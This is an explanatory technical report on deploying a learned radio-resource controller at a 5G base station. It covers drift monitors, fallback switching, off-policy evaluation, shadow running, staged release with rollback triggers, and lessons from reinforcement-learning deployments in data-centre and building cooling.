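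An e-process can also be slow to react after a long quiet period. With only $\delta=1$ in the formula, its logarithm typically falls by 0.5 per normal reading. After ten quiet seconds, a rise of one standard deviation would take another ten seconds just to bring $E_t$ back to its starting value. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every step and combining them, by adding them up or using a CUSUM-style rule. False alarms will then happen eventually, but the average time before one is guaranteed to be at least $1/\alpha$ steps.

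In tests of OpenTwin with a real 5G software stack, the drift detector raised an alarm for five of the eight planned traffic changes, each within one report. Of the other three, one began while the twin was already restarting, and for two, the filters that correct the twin's output adapted by themselves. That helped keep the twin accurate, but a safety monitor must also detect that the traffic has changed, so it should check the uncorrected prediction error too.

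### How switching can cause harm

A fallback that is safe in normal conditions can still fail if it takes over in the middle of a problem. Suppose the fallback always gives emergency calls 12 blocks. Over a poor channel, these carry 240 kilobits per period, which is the highest average traffic in the operating envelope. If the learned controller leaves a backlog of 600 kilobits and traffic stays at 240 kilobits per period, the backlog never clears. A fallback with 18 emergency blocks would clear it in five periods, though some of the data would still be late. As in the Simplex design, the system has to switch while the fallback can still recover.

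The fallback may rely on the same faulty estimate as the learned controller. For the callers behind the building, the baseline would use the same outdated channel report and allocate six blocks when they need twelve, so switching to it would do little to help them.

Some fallbacks avoid this by using less information. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) recommends that traffic lights fall back to fixed-time plans with a pedestrian phase in every cycle, so people can cross even if the button or detector has failed. The base station could similarly reserve enough emergency blocks for a poor channel, regardless of the reports. This wastes capacity, which is acceptable for a few minutes but would be too wasteful as a permanent rule.

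The system can also keep switching between controllers. The learned controller might let the video queue grow until the fallback takes over and shortens it. When the monitor returns control, the queue starts growing again. Saxena and colleagues warn that several guardrails can cause a similar cycle if correcting one violation causes another. For example, a fallback that protects emergency calls might leave the sensors with too few resources, and a sensor guardrail might then switch the learned controller back on. A single decision module should therefore receive all the alarms and apply a fixed order of priority.

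### Testing the switch

Engineers should test the fallback from the states in which it would take over. They can save the simulator's state, including queues and reports in transit, at each alarm in the test campaign and start the fallback from there. They should also include cases where the alarm comes late or doesn't come at all. Each test measures how long the queues take to recover and how much emergency data arrives late during recovery. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* also calls for drills before deployment, which can expose faults that the simulator doesn't model, such as a switch command that never reaches the equipment.

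Another approach keeps a fallback available throughout normal operation. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this with model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead. At each step, the controller calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action. Because the system has already taken the fallback plan's first action, it can continue with the rest if the monitor detects a fault at the next step. This is guaranteed only if the monitor has not missed an earlier fault.

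The monitor needs at least one source of information that doesn't share the controller's likely faults. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem for radio networks whose measurements an attacker may have corrupted. Since nobody has verified the learned controller, a false measurement that prevents the switch to the fallback removes the main protection.

The base station can check the phones' channel-quality reports against its own count of delivered data. If four emergency blocks deliver 80 kilobits while data are still waiting, each block carried 20 kilobits, whatever the phones reported. This check takes one period and doesn't depend on the estimator. It works only when data remain in the queue, because an idle slice delivers little even over a good channel.

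### Returning control and calling an operator

Queues may be short only because the fallback is running, so normal readings don't prove that the learned controller is ready to return. Before it returns, it can run in the background, receiving live inputs and proposing allocations that the station doesn't use. The operator can then check whether the proposals pass the filter, but can't tell what would have happened if the station had used them.

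Control should return to the learned controller only after the fault has ended, the estimator has fresh reports, and the controller's input history contains no readings from the fault. The queue threshold for returning should be lower than the one that triggered the switch. For example, if the fallback takes over when the video queue passes 20 megabits, it could keep control until the queue falls below 10. A minimum dwell time on the fallback, such as one minute, also limits rapid switching. This minimum should apply only to returning, because a delay in leaving the learned controller could put callers at risk.

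*Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends strengthening the response as a problem continues, first by tightening limits on actions, then by switching to a conservative policy, and finally by requiring human approval. It treats the choice of thresholds as a trade-off among missed problems, false alarms, delay and reviewers' workload. If the base station has 0.9 false alarms a day and one real problem a week, about six alarms in seven are false, and staff may stop taking them seriously. Some switches to the fallback should therefore happen without alerting an operator. The rules for the base station might look like this.

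| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One proposal breaks a rule | The filter corrects it and the system logs it. |
| A report is over 200 ms old, or blocks carry less than a third of their reported capacity | The fallback takes over at once with enough emergency blocks for a poor channel. |
| The drift detector raises an alarm | The fallback takes over for at least one minute. |
| The learned controller loses control for the third time in an hour | The fallback stays in charge until an operator approves a return. |
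| The emergency queue is still growing after two seconds on the fallback | The system calls an operator immediately and gives emergency calls all 30 blocks. |

No operator can respond within 300 milliseconds, so the automatic part of each response must be safe without human intervention. The operator then finds the cause and decides whether to return control to the learned controller, retrain it or roll back to an earlier release. To support this, the log must record the state at the time of the switch, the signal that triggered it, the action taken and the reason for that action.

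## Moving from the simulator to live service

Once a monitor and a tested fallback are in place, the operator can start letting the learned controller act on real traffic. The operator should hand over control in stages, because each stage can expose faults that the previous one couldn't, and a fault does less harm while the controller has little power.

| Stage | Entry condition | Evidence gained | Stop condition |
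|---|---|---|---|
| Logged data | The controller is frozen and has passed its simulated tests | Its responses to real reports, and estimated results for some choices | The log contains too few of the choices it would make |
| Shadow running | Replaying the log produced no illegal or late outputs | Timing, legality and disagreements with the baseline on live reports | A decision misses its deadline, or an illegal one passes the filter |
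| Limited release | A drill showed that the fallback takes over at this station | Effects of the controller's own decisions, within tight limits | Any emergency data arrive late |
| Randomised comparison | Limited release ended without a stop | The difference from the baseline in similar conditions | Near misses are clearly more common than under the baseline |
| Full service | The comparison met criteria written in advance | Rare events and slow changes | Any rollback trigger in the release record |

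After a stop, the baseline takes over while engineers look for the cause. If they change the controller, it goes back to the earliest stage whose evidence the change affects.

Radio engineers have no standard version of this table. Lu and colleagues find support in the literature for moving from offline tests to testbeds and then to limited live use, but no common protocol for promoting a controller from one stage to the next. The field also lacks agreed promotion criteria, formats for logged decisions and interfaces for rollback. Barker and colleagues propose a similar sequence, ending with control of selected cells, slices or services, and want each promotion to depend on stored evidence. Neither paper gives pass marks, so each operator has to set its own.

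### Estimating results from logged data

Off-policy evaluation uses the station's logs, recorded under the baseline controller, to estimate what would have happened under a different controller. Its simplest form, importance weighting, gives a logged outcome more weight if the new controller is more likely than the baseline to make the choice that led to it.

Suppose the operator has added randomness to the baseline. In one common situation, the baseline gives emergency calls 8 blocks with probability 0.8 and 12 blocks with probability 0.2. The new controller would choose 8 with probability 0.1 and 12 with probability 0.9.

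| Emergency blocks | Logged decisions | Late deliveries | Weight | Weighted late deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800 | 40 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 | 5 |
| 12 | 200 | 2 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 | 9 |

The baseline was late in 42 of 1,000 decisions, or 4.2 per cent. The estimate for the new controller is 14 in 1,000, or 1.4 per cent, but two late deliveries at 12 blocks account for 9 of those 14. If only one delivery at that distance had been late, the estimate would have been 0.95 per cent, and if three had been late, it would have been 1.85 per cent.

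Decisions also affect the queues that later decisions face, so an episode needs the product of all its weights. If $\mu$ is the old controller, $\pi$ the new one and $C_i$ the cost of logged episode $i$, the estimate from $n$ episodes of $T$ decisions is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}\right)C_i,$$

where $o_{i,t}$ contains everything that either controller used to make its choice.

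The product makes the variance explode. In the example, the average weight is 1, but the average squared weight is

$$0.8\times0.125^2+0.2\times4.5^2\approx4.06.$$

If the situation repeats for ten decisions, or one second, the product of the ten weights has an average square of $4.06^{10}$, about 1.2 million. The operator would need roughly 1.2 million logged seconds to learn as much as from one second of running the new controller. Most of these products are close to zero, and a few very large ones determine the estimate.

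Even very similar controllers have this problem over a whole episode. If the old one chooses between two allocations with equal probability and the new one with probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, the average squared weight is only 1.01 for a single decision but about $10^{26}$ for the 6,000 decisions in a ten-minute episode.

Engineers can cap the weights to reduce the variance, but this biases the estimate. In the first example, a cap of 2 lowers the estimate from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent, which makes the new controller look safer than it does without the cap.

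More logged data does not help if the old controller never made choices that the new one makes. Suppose the baseline always gave 8 blocks and was late 5 per cent of the time, while the new controller gives 8 blocks one time in ten and 12 blocks otherwise. Every record then has a weight of 0.1, and the estimated late rate is 0.5 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 90.5 per cent, because the log has no results for 12 blocks. The problem can be detected from the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.1 here.

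*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that researchers at Google, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane trained for the chillers of two large sites. The existing control rules were deterministic and rarely changed many of their settings. A neural network trained on records of the chillers running under those rules could predict energy use well while ignoring the actions completely, which made it useless for choosing an action. The team therefore tested how the network's predictions responded to changes in the settings. In one test, they changed a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected.

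The log can also be wrong. Lu and colleagues point out that a network may record measurements, commands and outcomes in separate services and at different times. At the base station, a 200-millisecond mismatch would pair each result with an allocation two decisions too early or too late.

Off-policy evaluation is still useful for simple choices. If the baseline picks its number of spare emergency blocks at random each hour, comparing two settings needs only one weight per hour. But the method can't provide meaningful evidence about R3, the limit of one episode in 10,000 with late emergency data, for a network that decides ten times a second.

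### What shadow running can and can't show

In shadow running, the learned controller receives live reports and computes an allocation in every period, but the station uses the baseline's allocation. Lu and colleagues list the faults this can reveal, including late decisions, actions that the equipment doesn't support and constraint violations. One week at the base station yields about six million decisions, which are made from real reports that contain gaps and are passed through the live software.

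Shadow running can't show the effects of the learned controller's decisions. Suppose 240 kilobits of emergency data arrive in every period over a poor channel, and the reports are accurate. The baseline allocates 14 blocks, two more than it needs, and clears the queue. The learned controller proposes 11, which would carry 220 kilobits. The next report again shows only the new arrivals, because the baseline cleared the rest, so the learned controller proposes 11 again. The log shows a shortage of one block in every period.

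In live service, 20 kilobits would be left in the queue each period. After ten seconds, the queue would hold 2 megabits, unless the controller responded to its growth by adding blocks. Shadow running can't show whether the controller would do so, because the queue never grows during shadow running.

Shadow testing can also make a good controller look bad. If the baseline lets a backlog build up, the learned controller has to propose allocations for a backlog that it might have prevented. Agreement with the baseline is a poor criterion for passing, because the operator wants the new controller for the cases where it decides differently.

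The estimator that feeds the shadow controller must receive the allocation in force, because it subtracts the data that the station delivered. If it received the shadow proposal instead, it would subtract deliveries that never happened. A network that takes recent allocations as inputs will receive the baseline's, which may be unlike any history in its training data.

### Limited release

The first live decisions should carry little risk of harm. The operator might start with one station in quiet hours, where the baseline sets the emergency allocation and the learned controller only divides the remaining blocks between video and sensors. Next, the learned controller could give emergency calls more blocks than the baseline would, but never fewer. Lu and colleagues describe a related method by Gassert and Althoff in which the existing policy stays in charge while the learned one gradually gains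 control of selected states.

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on operating logs without a simulator. The operator of a data centre in China first let it run four of the eleven cooling units in a server room, then six, and finally all eleven. Until then, the other units kept their conventional controllers, which presumably could have made up for some of the learned controller's mistakes.

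Starting with few stations limits the harm a faulty controller can do, but it also limits the evidence about how often the controller fails. One station runs 1,008 ten-minute episodes in a week. If none fails, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 340. Thirty stations with no failures could lower that bound to about one in 10,000 if their episodes were independent, but the same storm or football match may affect many stations at once. If the controller fails in one episode out of 100, one station would have about ten failures that week, and thirty stations would have about 300. The operator should therefore begin with one station and accept the weaker bound.

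Stopping at the first late emergency delivery is a sensible rule at this stage. A controller that only just meets R3 would trigger it in about one week in ten, and an unnecessary stop requires little more than an investigation.

### Randomised comparison

A month of limited release without problems doesn't show that the learned controller is better than the baseline, because traffic may have been light. The Puffer trials addressed this by randomly assigning each viewing session to an algorithm. A base station has only one set of blocks, so the two controllers have to run at different times.

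Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and the existing rules during a three-month trial at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on every day of the week over each fortnight. They discarded data from the first two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

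The base station could use the same design, with a coin toss deciding which controller goes first in each pair of days. That would prevent anything that happens every second day from favouring one controller. The period discarded after each switch must be long enough for the queues to lose the effect of the previous controller, which takes several minutes near full load.

Three months of alternation would give each controller about 6,500 episodes. A controller that only just met R3 would probably have no failures in that time, so the operator would learn almost nothing from comparing failures. Comparing waits over 200 milliseconds is more informative, as long as the operator chooses that measure before the trial.

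In full service, the controller then runs for more hours and at more stations. The filter, monitor and fallback stay in place, and running the baseline on a few randomly chosen days can show whether the benefit lasts.

### What the developers of deployed controllers report

The best-documented deployments are in cooling. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes Google's move from a system that recommended settings to one that applies them itself. The recommendations had already provided more evidence than shadow running would have, because operators carried them out and could see the effects.

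Meta (2022) built a simulator to test cooling policies because a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained in such a simulator that has set the airflow at one pilot region since 2021. In 2024, Meta was extending the approach to other existing data centres.

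| Developer's account | Before direct control | Limits in force | Missing from the main account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao, 2018 | Recommendations from a system developed in 2016, which operators carried out themselves | Rejection of low-confidence actions, checks in the cloud and on site, a narrowed operating range, fallback to rules, human override | Tests of the automatic version, and how often the fallback took over |
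| Luo and colleagues, 2022 | Tests of the network's predictions | 59 constraints on actions, 24 on predicted measurements, and the building's own safety checks | Results for any single, fixed version |
| Meta, 2024 | Training in a physics-based simulator | Fixed temperature and humidity ranges, with control of airflow only | The simulator's error, the fallback and the method of comparison |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2025 | Training on logs | Control of a few cooling units at first | The fallback, and energy used by the chillers |

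Reported savings are measured against different baselines. Gamble and Gao compare efficiency with past performance, and report a 12 per cent improvement when automatic control began and about 30 per cent after nine months. Changes in weather, load or equipment could therefore account for part of the gain. Their graph also shows a trailing twelve-month average, although automatic control had been running for only nine months, and they don't explain what the average covers.

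*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Google's earlier claim of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy in 2016 drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public account could equally describe predictive control. But Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is some evidence that Google's system did use reinforcement learning.

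Luo and colleagues report the strongest comparison. Their controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the existing rules at a university campus and 13 per cent less at a mixed-use building. It saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The team retrained the controller every day on all the data collected so far and fixed software faults during the trial. The savings therefore came from a series of controllers, and the last version had much less than three months of testing.

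The controller kept measurements such as temperatures within their safety limits most of the time, about as often as the existing rules did. Some of those limits were too tight for either the controller or the rules to meet, and the team revised them with Trane. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the controller returns control to the existing rules when no available action is safe.

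Meta reports average savings of 4 per cent in water and 20 per cent in the energy used by supply fans, which is only part of the energy used for cooling. If a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, as Zhan and colleagues state, running it 7 per cent slower saves 20 per cent of its energy. Such a small change in the controller's decisions counts in favour of its safety, since its settings may have stayed close to ones that the old rules had already used.

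Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21 per cent. The highest figures, 21 per cent in one server room and 20 per cent in the other, come from autumn tests with all the cooling units, which lasted 24 hours in the first room and about 55 in the second. The team compared these tests with conventional control on two days in May. The measure divides the energy used by the cooling units by the energy used by the servers, so it leaves out the plant that chills the water. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves slightly, which may have shifted some energy use to that plant.

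In the longest comparison, which was fairer, the learned controller ran four units for 14 days and the conventional controller then ran them for the next 14. The learned controller was more efficient at every server load, and both kept the cold aisles below the 25-degree limit.

Zhan and colleagues also report no safety violations in over 2,000 hours, or 12,000 ten-minute periods. Most of those hours probably resembled one another, but even if the periods were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 4,000, which falls short of what R3 requires. In their small test room, which had 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit, two other learning methods saved energy by letting the air get too warm, which is good evidence that a cooling controller can save energy and still be unsafe.

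*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms. These accounts support that view. Developers also choose which deployments to write about, so an operator can't estimate from four successes how often such releases fail. Errors in cooling are also easier to correct than errors in handling emergency calls, because a room takes minutes to heat up and a controller that decides every five minutes leaves people time to step in.

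Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to write and improve programs. It found a scheduling rule for Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's clusters. The rule is readable code rather than a neural network, so engineers can inspect it and predict its choice for any input. This removes much of the need for the solvers that check neural networks. However, a readable rule can still starve a job or react badly to old data, so it needs the same staged release. The rule's use in Borg is not evidence that a neural scheduler would be safe there.

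### What a change does to earlier evidence

Every test result applies to a particular combination of network, estimator, filter, equipment and traffic. When one of them changes, the operator has to work out which results depended on it.

| Change | Evidence that may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Proofs, failure rates and live results | All solver queries, simulated tests on new seeds, shadow running and limited release |
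| New estimator or recalibrated sensor | Any result that depended on the old errors | Estimator accuracy, simulated tests with the new errors, shadow running |
| New radio equipment or neighbouring cell | The simulator's validation, the operating envelope and the monitor's thresholds | Simulator comparison, simulated tests, false-alarm rate, limited release |
| New filter or fallback | Tests of the whole system | Filter tests, switching drills, simulated tests |
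| New computer or control software | Timing, and proof that commands take effect | Delay from measurement to allocation, a comparison of commanded and applied allocations, shadow running |

Daily retraining suited the chillers but would be hard to justify for emergency calls. The simulated campaign for one traffic pattern takes about eight hours, so the operator could repeat it every night, but would then replace each version before learning much about it from limited release. Testing a new version every night would also make it much more likely that an unsafe one would eventually pass by luck.

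Repairing a sensor can cause a failure if the controller has learned to correct for the sensor's error. Luo and colleagues found that their controller had learned to correct for some badly calibrated sensors, and they also observed a sudden jump in readings after a recalibration. Suppose the base station's queue reports had always been 10 per cent too high, and the network had learned to discount them. After a repair, the network would treat an accurate report of 240 kilobits as a true queue of 218. Over a poor channel, it would then allocate 11 blocks when the callers need 12.

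In *RANPILOT*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of new equipment on a 5G testbed with real phones. One of their controllers used reinforcement learning to assign resource blocks and move users between cells. After they added a cell, the controller needed 26 minutes of further learning to get back to near its best throughput. When they later changed its inputs and reward to suit video streaming, it needed 21 minutes to reduce stalls. Adapting it first with simulated data for the planned change cut those times to 4 and 3 minutes.

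Preparing for a planned change is clearly better than waiting for the controller to adapt, but the base station makes 2,400 decisions in 4 minutes. The study measured throughput and stalls, so it doesn't show whether a rare safety limit held during the adaptation. The simulated data were much less realistic for a site with no earlier recordings. An operator could run the baseline during the change and return to the learned controller only after it passes the tests in the table.

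New equipment can also stop the monitor from working properly. When Yu and colleagues connected two radio units to one processing unit, an existing fault detector missed every case of the resulting congestion. With two separate cells, more than half of its alarms were false. When they added a cell, only about 8 per cent of the traffic differed strongly from the training data, but a separate model that predicted network speed made its largest errors on that 8 per cent. A check of average similarity could easily miss this small share.

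Operators also need to retest the rollback version after a change. If an operator adds a cell and then restores last year's controller, nobody will have tested that controller on the present network. Barker and colleagues recommend tying each model version to the software on which engineers validated it. An operator can therefore treat a rollback version's validation as expired until the version passes tests on the new equipment.

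### A release record for the base station

A release record keeps the decision and its evidence in one place. Lu and colleagues describe proposals to version the data, simulated environment, model, training settings and code together, so that engineers can trace a result to the system that produced it. The example below, with all entries illustrative, covers the step where the learned controller first affects emergency calls.

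| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Limited release at one station, from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m., for four weeks |
| Versions | Network 14, estimator 6, filter 9, monitor 4, fallback 3, simulator 22, radio software 5.1 |
| Controller's authority | May give emergency calls more blocks than the baseline would, never fewer |
| Earlier stages | Three weeks of shadow running with no missed deadlines; two weeks dividing only video and sensor blocks |
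| Approved by | The head of radio operations and the head of the independent test team |
| Approval ends | After four weeks, or when any listed version changes |

Evidence and remaining risk should be listed next to each requirement, so that a strong result for one requirement can't hide a weak result for another.

| Requirement | Evidence | Open risk |
|---|---|---|
| R1 and R2: block total and emergency minimum | The filter passed on all 89,373 possible inputs | A software update could create a way round the filter |
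| R3: late emergency data | 30,000 clean simulated episodes for each of 12 traffic patterns | Engineers have checked the simulator against only two real surges |
| R4: shrinking video queue | The queue shrank on average in 200 one-hour simulations | No tests above 95 per cent load |
| R5: sensor waiting time | The longest simulated wait was 52 seconds | A broken sensor looks the same as an idle one |
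| R6: size of changes | The filter passed on all 246,016 pairs of successive allocations | A false emergency report could trigger the exemption |

The approvers accept the risk for R3 because the controller can't reduce the emergency allocation and runs only in quiet hours. The same evidence wouldn't justify full service, since a month of quiet nights is unlikely to include a motorway pile-up.

The rollback triggers have to be specific enough for software to act on them without waiting for a meeting.

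| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Any emergency data wait longer than 300 milliseconds | Switch to the fallback and end the release |
| Waits over 200 milliseconds are twice as common as under the baseline at the same hours | Switch to the baseline and investigate |
| The filter changes more than 1 per cent of proposals in an hour | Switch to the baseline and check the inputs |
| A running version differs from the record | Switch to the baseline until the approvers sign a new record |

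The station's decision log should also record which controller version made each decision and its result, as Barker and colleagues recommend. On the first night, the operator should deliberately set off one of these triggers and confirm from the radio equipment's own measurements that the baseline's allocation has taken effect.
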